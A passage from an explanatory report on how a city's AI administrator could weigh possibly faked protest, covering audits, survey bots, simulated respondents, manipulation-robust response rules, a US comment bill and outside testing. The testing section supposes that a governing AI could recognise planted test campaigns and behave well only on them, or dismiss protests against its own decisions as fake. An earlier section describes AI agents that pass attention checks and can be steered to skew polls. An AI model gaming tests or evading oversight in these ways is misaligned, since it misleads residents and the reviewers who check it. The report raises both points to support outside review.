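| Reopen at 5,000 complaints | 32% | 28% | 0 |
| Investigate at 5,000 complaints | 3% | 35% | 40 |
| Investigate at 1,000 complaints | 4% | 15% | 51 |

If the city adds an inquiry but keeps the same protest threshold, it will miss more real hardship, because harmed riders must now both reach the threshold and have the inquiry confirm their hardship. The benefit comes from lowering the threshold so that smaller protests trigger an inquiry. The city can do this because a false alarm now leads only to an inquiry, whereas before it put an unnecessary bus back on the road.

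The owner also has less to gain if complaints trigger an inquiry instead of automatically reopening the route. With the threshold at 5,000, a campaign raises the chance of an inquiry into a harmless closure from 3% to 100%, and the inquiry wrongly supports him 10% of the time. His expected gain is 0.97 × 0.10 × $200,000, or about $19,400, compared with about $194,000 if 5,000 complaints reopened the route automatically. But $19,400 is still far more than the $2,500 his fakes would cost. The campaign would stop being worthwhile only if the inquiry were wrong less than about 1.3% of the time, or if identity checks made fakes several times more expensive.

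#### Delay, false alarms and the demand for an answer

A patient who needs dialysis can't wait two months for a survey. The administrator can check records within days and provide temporary help while slower checks continue. If the closure would cost riders $50,000 a week and a minibus that prevents this costs $10,000, even a 36% chance of harm justifies running it, because the expected loss it prevents is $18,000. But temporary help gives organizers a new reason to fake an emergency. A minibus that goes to the clinic but not the shopping center would meet the urgent need without rewarding the owner.

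Someone could also exhaust the city's budget with fake alarms. A $30,000 survey costs 12 times as much as the 5,000 fakes that trigger it, and the sender might only want to distract investigators from something else. The city could check records first and put questions about several alarms into one regular survey. It could also reserve some inquiries for decisions picked at random, so that alarms couldn't use up its whole capacity. These measures would limit the damage, but real grievances might still wait longer.

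The most serious objection is that protest is a demand for an answer from those who govern as well as evidence, and a survey of other people doesn't give the protesters that answer. If the city had a duty to consult a neighborhood and didn't, the residents' complaint is valid even if 90% of the city is content. So the city should use the inquiry to settle factual questions about harm and opinion, but it should also reply to the protesters, publish its findings and let them dispute how it investigated. Answering a fake campaign would take little work, because 5,000 copies of one argument need only one reply.

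### Auditing a random sample of signatories

The administrator can also randomly sample the protest itself. It might pick 200 of the 5,000 complaints, contact the named senders at addresses the city already holds, and ask whether they sent the complaint and how the closure has affected them. This takes much less work than checking everyone, and the organizer can't predict which names the city will pick.

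Suppose 100 people reply and 90 of them confirm. It is tempting to conclude that 90% of the complaints are authentic, but that assumes the other 100 people would have given similar answers. If r is the share who reply and c is the share of those who confirm, the authentic share of the sample could be anywhere from

r × c to r × c + (1 − r)

| Share who reply | Share of replies that confirm | Possible authentic share |
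|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81–91% |
| 50% | 90% | 45–95% |
| 10% | 90% | 9–99% |

The follow-up in Los Angeles, with five replies from 172 people, was even less informative than the bottom row. Contacting more people by the same method wouldn't help. Visiting a random 30 of the 100 people who didn't reply would be better. If the visitors reach all 30 and 18 confirm, the best estimate for the whole sample is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

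Treating people as fake because they don't identify themselves can make the data worse. Mercer's study covered 11,114 people who took an online survey open to anyone. When asked, 49% gave their names and addresses, which the study checked against a national voter database. Keeping only the people it could match would have discarded 64% of the sample, most of them genuine respondents.

Mercer treated saying yes to almost everything as a sign of bogus answers. Only 3% of the people who withheld their details did this, compared with 12% of those who gave them. Removing everyone who could not be matched to a real voter raised the share who answered this way from 7% to 12%. Some bogus respondents had evidently given a real voter's details, though perhaps not their own.

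Those people wanted a reward for finishing the survey, so they had a reason to cooperate that a fake complainant may not have. But an honest rider may also stay silent if she distrusts a letter from the city that closed her bus route.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Mercer's survey also included trap questions, such as whether people had ever visited the International Space Station. One in ten said yes. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share who said yes to almost everything from 7% to 1%. That was in November 2024, and AI can now pass such tests.

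*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys as a person of a given age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and AIs to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. Westwood also showed that an operator can instruct it to push a poll in a chosen direction. If 1,000 people split 52% to 48% in a survey that anyone can join, adding 41 fake answers for the losing side is enough to reverse the result.

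In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing a check is much easier than going unnoticed on a survey platform, because companies such as Prolific track each participant's devices and behavior over time. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can test his main claims.

So far, the best field evidence supports the critics. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study of about 4,800 answers collected through 12 companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On a 13th platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%, but those answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific funded the study and built its detector, which outside researchers can't examine. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed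 by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. The agents were four commercial chatbots and one of Prolific's own, so the trial doesn't show how well the detector would catch an agent that an outsider built to evade it.

Other tests suggest that such an agent could get through. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors did little better than chance when an agent completed the whole survey in character. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Off-the-shelf agents are less of a threat. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three that can operate a web browser and found that they sometimes refused to give personal opinions and sometimes admitted to being AI when asked.

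The field study measured what people do for small payments. Someone with $200,000 at stake has much more reason to build a good agent, so an administrator shouldn't rely on online surveys that anyone can join. If the city instead mails a single-use code to randomly chosen addresses, an agent can answer only for a household that received one. Some of those households may still ask a chatbot to fill in the form.

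The administrator also can't assume that a poll run by someone else had any respondents. In October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had used fabricated data in its election surveys. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the company called this an experiment to expose the polling industry's weaknesses. The numbers had reached major news outlets and poll trackers, and a Senate candidate in Michigan said the fake numbers drove away donors and contributed to her withdrawal, according to *‘It killed us’* (Shmilovitz, 2026). If the owner cites a poll showing that the public wants the route back, the administrator should ask for the raw data and recruitment records, or run its own survey.

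### Simulated residents

Instead of running the survey, an AI administrator could use a language model to predict how each of the city's residents would answer. This would cost very little, and organizers could not add fake participants. But because no residents would take part, the poll's value would depend entirely on how accurate the predictions are.

Current models still predict elections less accurately than real polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used a version of GPT-6 to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, five weeks before the election. The simulations' root-mean-square error on the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulations were right about the winner in nine races, and the polling averages in ten. Verasight has an interest in this result because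 it sells surveys of real people, but it fixed its forecasts before anyone voted. Fourteen races are also too few to measure the gap precisely.

Elections are an easy case because the public record contains so much about how people vote. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on President Trump's approval rating but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A question about a recently closed bus route would be both new and obscure, so the error could be large there too.

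In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, by now an old model, the profiles and past answers of 1,271 Baltimore residents. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before 1,161 people answered them. Half of the predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model predicted that residents typically walk a few times a week, when their typical answer was a few times a month. An administrator that trusted this prediction might conclude that riders could easily manage without a bus.

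The simulated residents' answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 among real people. This is a serious defect for checking protest, because the people a closure hurts badly are the ones who give unusual answers. Simulating more people wouldn't fix it, since the model would repeat the same mistakes.

The errors don't always point the same way, which makes them hard to correct. Verasight's simulations understated the differences between demographic groups, while *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that Pew's exaggerated them and portrayed some opinions as nearly universal. Pew's simulations were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Predicting individuals is even harder. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with AI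 copies of themselves on 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only 0.20.

Gallup is more optimistic. It built AI agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel and found the agents' answers close enough to real ones to justify further testing, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. That suggests simulations might eventually help with familiar questions, but the administrator needs to know how a policy is affecting people who have only just begun to experience it.

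Simulations are more useful for designing a survey than for replacing it. In Baltimore, they predicted fairly well how the new questions would rank by average answer, and very well how they would rank by the difference between city and county residents' answers. The city could use simulations to choose which questions to ask its 500 riders, as long as it still conducts the survey.

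## Setting, publishing and testing the response rule

Before it has any survey results, the city has to decide whether to open an inquiry and how much temporary help to send, with little evidence except the protest itself.

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how strongly a decision-maker should react to data that people manipulate more when the reward is greater. Their examples are search engines, online shops and colleges. The model applies to an AI administrator only if organizers know roughly how strongly it reacts and plan their campaigns accordingly.

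### How strongly to react

Suppose the administrator gives each neighborhood replacement bus service according to how much it protests:

service = b × protest + a constant

Here b is the strength of the reaction. At b = 0 the administrator ignores protest, and at b = 1 it takes protest at face value. Each neighborhood's protest depends on b too:

protest = true grievance + b × gaming ability

Gaming ability covers how cheaply a group can inflate its protest and how willing it is to do so. A neighborhood with a rich shopping-center owner has a lot of it. (The full model multiplies this term by a further number for how easy the data are to manipulate, which is 1 here.)

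The administrator wants service to match the true grievance, and its loss is the average squared difference between them. The constant can subtract the average inflation, so only differences in inflation between neighborhoods do harm. If grievance and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the loss is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The (1 − b)² term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in grievance. The b⁴ term is the loss from responding to manipulation. This loss grows quickly with b because a higher b both increases the inflation and gives it more influence.

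Frankel and Kartik also split the total in a way that shows where the loss comes from:

lost information = b² / (1 + b²)

misuse of information = (1 + b²) × (b − 1/(1 + b²))²

Lost information is the error that would remain even if the administrator made the best use of the protest it sees. To do that, it would react with strength 1/(1 + b²), the slope from regressing past grievances on past protests. Misuse is the extra error from reacting more or less strongly than that.

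| Rule | b | Lost information | Misuse | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore protest | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Take protest at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the rule stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commit to a weaker reaction | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Taking protest at face value is as bad as ignoring it. An administrator that noticed this might re-estimate the rule from new data. Starting from b = 1, it would find that 0.5 fits best. Organizers would then manipulate less, so the next estimate would rise to 0.8. The following estimates would be 0.61 and 0.73, and they would eventually settle at 0.68. At that point the reaction exactly fits the data, so misuse is zero.

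A reaction of 0.59 is still better. Misuse is lowest at 0.68, so a slightly weaker reaction hardly increases it, but immediately reduces manipulation. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces lost information by 0.06 and increases misuse by 0.03. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best reaction is always weaker than the one that re-estimating leads to, as long as that one is positive. If grievance and gaming ability are unrelated, the best reaction is at least about 79% as strong.

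### Keeping to the rule

The rule works only if the administrator commits to it in advance and keeps to it even when departing from it later looks better. Once organizers have adjusted to a reaction of 0.59, re-estimating from the data will give 0.74. If the administrator switched to 0.74 before organizers noticed, its loss would fall from 0.29 to 0.26. But organizers would then expect 0.74 and manipulate more, and further re-estimates would lead back to 0.68 and a loss of 0.32. The administrator would gain 0.03 once and lose about 0.03 in every later round.

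An AI that keeps retraining on recent protests would drift back to 0.68 by default, because ordinary training selects the rule that best fits the data it has. It might not settle there. In Frankel and Kartik's equations, if gaming ability varies three times as much as grievance, repeated re-estimation eventually makes the AI's reaction alternate between 0.87 and 0.13. Organizers who noticed the pattern could save their campaigns for the rounds at 0.87. The loss in those rounds would be about 5.2, five times the loss from ignoring protest altogether.

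The city can solve this by setting b by ordinance instead of letting the AI learn it. The AI could still improve its estimates of harm from surveys and records, but the ordinance would fix how strongly it may react to protest alone. Only the council could change b, on a set schedule and not in the middle of a dispute. It would sometimes need to do so. For example, if chatbots make complaints much easier to fake, the best b falls.

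A simple rule makes this easier. In slides on the same work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that more complicated rules can usually do better than a straight-line rule, but that straight-line rules are easier to verify and commit to. A city also has an advantage over a bank because it has no rival that could exploit its restraint. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose money to its competitors.

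*Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) describes an unusual way to stay skeptical. In its model, someone designs a test of his own proposal and reports the result to a decision maker, who can audit the report. If audits always reveal the true result, he gains nothing by lying, but he designs a test whose favorable result is only just enough to convince the decision maker.

In the bus example, the administrator starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of harm and acts at 50%. The owner could commission a study that finds hardship after every harmful closure and after a quarter of harmless ones. A finding of hardship would raise the estimate to exactly 50%, so the study would have no value to the administrator. If audits sometimes failed, the administrator would have good reason to doubt reports it couldn't confirm, and the owner would need a more rigorous study to persuade it.

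This doesn't justify checking complaints less, because it depends on the interested party designing the evidence. The administrator can avoid the problem by designing the study itself. Alonso and Câmara found that an administrator that can't do so should have one person design the test and another report the result, even if both have the same bias.

### Groups that can't organize

Reacting less to protest may seem unfair to groups that have trouble being heard. The model shows how much they lose. For example, suppose two neighborhoods each have a grievance 2 units above average, so each should get 2 extra units of service. One neighborhood's gaming ability is 1 unit below average, and the other's is 1 unit above.

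| Strength of reaction | Service for the poorly organized neighborhood | Service for the well-organized neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.53 |

Weakening the reaction from 0.68 to 0.59 gives the poorly organized neighborhood 0.07 less and the well-organized one 0.30 less. This narrows the gap, but the objection is still partly right, because the poorly organized neighborhood gets less than half of what it needs. No value of b would give it more than 1. It needs evidence that doesn't depend on protest, such as clinic records or a survey of riders.

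The best reaction changes if the people who suffer most are generally the least able to manipulate. Suppose the correlation between grievance and gaming ability is −0.8, and gaming ability varies only a fifth as much as grievance. The best reaction is then about 1.14, so the administrator should amplify protest instead of damping it. Because comfortable neighborhoods inflate their small complaints and desperate ones don't, the real differences between them look smaller than they are.

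But if gaming ability varies as much as grievance does, the same correlation lowers the best reaction from 0.59 to 0.53 and raises the loss from 0.29 to 0.51, because too much of the visible protest then comes from people with little to complain about. A designer therefore can't conclude that the administrator should react more just because the worst-off are weak, since the best reaction also depends on how much manipulation there is.

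The model's assumption that the administrator doesn't care about gaming ability also favors damping, but a group may campaign hard because it badly needs help. Frankel and Kartik found that if the administrator puts enough weight on matching that ability as well as the grievance (about 38% in this example), it should react more strongly than the re-estimated rule prescribes.

The model also assumes that honest people protest just as much when the administrator reacts less. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, they may stop protesting, so too weak a reaction could silence the people it was meant to protect.

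### The field experiment in Kenya

To apply these results, a designer has to know how easily people can manipulate each kind of evidence. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, though not what they said or wrote. The app imitated lenders that use such data to decide who gets a loan.

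The researchers first watched how people used their phones when nothing depended on it, then paid the same people to change one behavior at a time. One offer was 3 shillings for each text sent in a week, up to 250 shillings. The responses showed how much effort each change took. People found texts easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

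Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. Other offers rewarded looking intelligent or being very active on the phone. The app scored some participants with a standard rule, which weighted the behaviors that had best predicted the trait before anyone had a reason to cheat. It scored others with a robust rule, which also accounted for how easily people could fake each behavior. For income, the robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, but the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

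The researchers kept the rules secret from some participants and showed them to others. The table gives the typical error, in dollars of weekly reward, across all the traits:

| Rule | Kept secret | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, which anticipates manipulation, had an error only 8% higher when published than the standard rule had when kept secret.

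The experiment is encouraging but limited. The final comparison used only about 200 to 250 weekly observations for each of the four cells. Phone use also predicted income very poorly to begin with, explaining about 2% of the differences between people. Nobody organized the participants or had $200,000 at stake. The figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight have since revised and retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

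The method may apply to protest better than the numbers do. An administrator could give little weight to emailed complaints, which cost cents to fake, and more to people who attend a hearing. It would also have to allow for genuine riders who can't attend. To learn how much each kind of evidence costs to fake, the city could hire people to try. Asking experts is a cheaper substitute. In a separate survey, 177 people guessed how easily Kenyans could change their phone use. They overestimated how easy manipulation was, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured values.

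### Fixed thresholds and smooth responses

So far, each additional complaint has had the same effect as the last. Many governments instead use thresholds, as the UK Parliament does on its petitions website. The government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers those that reach 100,000 for debate. Signers give a name, an email address and a postcode, then click a link in an email to confirm.

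In 2016 more than four million people appeared to sign a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. At one point it showed over 39,000 signatures from Vatican City, which has fewer than 1,000 residents. The committee that runs the site removed about 77,000 signatures as fraudulent. These were less than 2% of the total, and the petition would have passed both thresholds without them. But 77,000 fraudulent signatures could have brought a petition with 23,000 real ones to the debate threshold.

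A threshold therefore makes fakes worthless in most cases and very valuable in a few. Suppose an inquiry into the bus closure starts automatically at 5,000 complaints. With the earlier figures, an inquiry into a harmless closure is worth $20,000 to the shopping-center owner. If 4,000 people have already complained, he can trigger it with 1,000 fakes, which would cost $490 at the price the broadband industry paid.

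A smoother rule would make the chance of an inquiry rise steadily with the number of complaints. If the chance reached 100% at N complaints, each fake would be worth $20,000/N to the owner, however many real complaints there were. If N were above about 40,800, he would have no reason to buy any. But 5,000 honest riders would then have only a 12% chance of an inquiry, which is far too low. If identity checks raised the price of a fake to $5, N could be as low as 4,000, and 1,000 honest riders would have a 25% chance.

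The city could run this as a public lottery by drawing the threshold at random between zero and N after complaints close. Frankel and Kartik cite research by Braverman and Garg that also recommends randomness when a decision has only two outcomes. But two neighborhoods with the same number of complaints could get different treatment, which residents might reasonably resent. The city could avoid this by making the size of the inquiry, rather than its probability, grow with the number of complaints.

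Fixed thresholds have the advantage of being easy to commit to, because anyone can see whether a petition has reached 100,000 signatures and whether the committee then considered it. The UK system also limits the damage from fakes by offering only a reply or a possible debate, neither of which changes policy by itself. An AI administrator could safely use fixed thresholds for small responses like these, but letting a fixed number of complaints reopen a bus route would be much riskier.

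### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

The case for secrecy is that people can't easily game a rule they don't know. In Kenya, participants who knew only that the app rewarded high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the rule rewarded the opposite. (These changes were too noisy to be statistically significant.)

An organized group has better ways to discover a rule. The owner could send small campaigns with different wording or timing to see which ones got a response, or he could hire a former official. Most honest riders would do neither, so a secret rule might protect them less than it appears to. Björkegren and colleagues add that once some people learn a rule, it can leak to everyone, and a designer who relied on secrecy would then face the 23% increase in error instead of the 8%.

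Secrecy also makes commitment hard to verify. Nobody outside the city could tell whether the administrator was keeping to 0.59 or had changed its reaction because this protest made it look bad. Riders whose complaints it rejected could not argue that it had misapplied its rule.

The best compromise is to publish the response rule and keep some of the fraud detection secret. Residents should know how much each kind of evidence counts, how many complaints lead to each response, and how to appeal. They don't need to know which timing patterns reveal a bot, since that would mostly help people who run bots. But an outside reviewer should see those details. Otherwise nobody outside the city could check how it identified fakes, just as Maani and Gilmore couldn't in Britain.

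### A US bill on computer-generated comments

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would require US agencies to publish how they handle such comments. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9643, in July 2026. Agencies would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment, and label mass comments, meaning large organized batches with the same substance. Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments, then 60 days to publish it where practicable.

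The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes mainly from software. A rider who asks a chatbot to make her case and sends the result herself would pass the separate check for a human sender, but her comment could still count as computer-generated. The bill doesn't tell agencies how much weight to give such comments. It also doesn't require them to find out whether the person named on a comment agreed to it, which was the main question about the emails in Los Angeles.

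The original text of H.R. 9643 let an agency post a single sample of a mass comment with the number of copies. A replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), dropped that option. This change may help outsiders detect impersonation, because they can contact the people named on comments only if the agency posts the names. Some agencies already post samples, though. Marcum and Haddad found that the Environmental Protection Agency had posted 2,095 of 121,798 submissions on a water rule, with 47 records representing mass campaigns.

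The House Oversight Committee approved the bill on July 22, 2026, by 24 votes to 19. According to Legis1, all the votes in favor came from Republicans and all the votes against from Democrats. In the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that he had changed the text to address Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill."

LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) page lists the committee vote as the bill's latest action. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. According to FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) page, an earlier version passed the House in 2024 and reached the Senate's calendar that December. That version did not become law.

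If H.R. 9643 passes, an agency head could still change the policy whenever they thought it appropriate, after consulting the White House budget office, so the bill would not create commitment in Frankel and Kartik's sense. A similar law for an AI administrator would need to limit when the rule can change as well as require its publication.

### Testing the administrator

The city needs to test whether the administrator reacts to protests as the published rule requires. This is easier with an AI than with a government agency, because testers can run a copy of the AI on invented or historical protests without affecting bus service.

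The simplest test measures b. Testers show the copy the same closure with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 similar complaints, and record how much service it recommends each time. If the response grows faster than the ordinance allows, the administrator isn't following the rule. The city should repeat this test after every retraining, because retraining could unintentionally change the response.

#### Planted campaigns and real grievances

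The city can measure how easily false protest succeeds by hiring a team to plant fake campaigns. The team should use all four methods of manipulation: inventing people, impersonating real ones, paying people to protest and exaggerating. It should have a realistic budget and time to adapt after each failure, because a test that uses only crude bots would mostly measure how well the administrator catches them. The team can recruit volunteers to impersonate and pay, so that it doesn't misuse anyone's name.

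The cost of a successful campaign matters more than the share of campaigns that succeed. If the team can get a harmless closure reversed for $3,000, someone with $200,000 at stake will try it. If it costs $300,000, most people won't, even if the team succeeds every time.

The opposite test replays real grievances. Testers collect past closures that records or inspections later proved harmful, and show the copy only the complaints that had arrived by the date of the original decision. They should include cases in which few people complained, since officials are more likely to have discovered the harm when many did, and avoid famous cases that the AI may have learned about in training.

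The administrator could get a perfect score on planted fakes by rejecting everything, or on real grievances by accepting everything, so the city has to publish both error rates together. It also has to publish the number of tests, because even if the administrator missed none of 60 real grievances, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

#### Error rates by group

An average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the administrator misses 15 of 100 real grievances:

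| Who complained | Real grievances replayed | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-organized groups | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Poorly organized groups | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Everyone | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The administrator misses most of the grievances of people who can't organize, even though the overall rate looks tolerable. The city should report results, including false accusations of fakery, by income, neighborhood, language and disability, and separately for people who complain without identity credentials.

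Testers should oversample small groups, as survey designers do, because a large gap between small samples can arise by chance. If the administrator missed 2 of 20 grievances from one group and 8 of 20 from another, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if the administrator treated both groups equally well.

#### Outside review

The administrator shouldn't run these tests on itself. The protests are often about its own decisions, and if it wrongly classifies them as fake, those decisions will look more popular than they are. The department whose policy people are protesting has the same conflict of interest, and so does the company that sells the AI.

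An outside reviewer needs its own evidence. Garcia Bourrée (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge*, showed that platforms can easily fool an auditor who relies on public data to check whether their algorithms are fair. The audited system can behave well on the cases it expects the auditor to use. A governing AI, or someone configuring it, could cheat in the same way if it could recognize the planted protest campaigns. The reviewer should therefore keep some test cases secret, replace them regularly and mix some into the live stream of complaints, with a safeguard that removes them before they can change a real policy.

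Outsiders can find faults that officials have missed, as Marcum and Haddad did with the inflated counts on regulations.gov. News reports had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the true number was about 165,000. After Marcum and Haddad published their findings in July, the agency that runs the site removed the faulty question, though the two can't say whether their work prompted the change.

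Marcum and Haddad then compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two numbers were close for most rules, but a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft was listed as having 656,575 comments received and four posted. They couldn't prove that somebody had inflated the count, but they could think of no other explanation.

They could do this work because the website publishes both numbers. But the agency never corrected the old totals, and their own test still inflates one of them by about a million. A city should therefore give its reviewer access to the data and the power to demand corrections. The reviewer should also hear appeals from people whose complaints the administrator has treated as fake, and be able to suspend the disputed decision while investigating.
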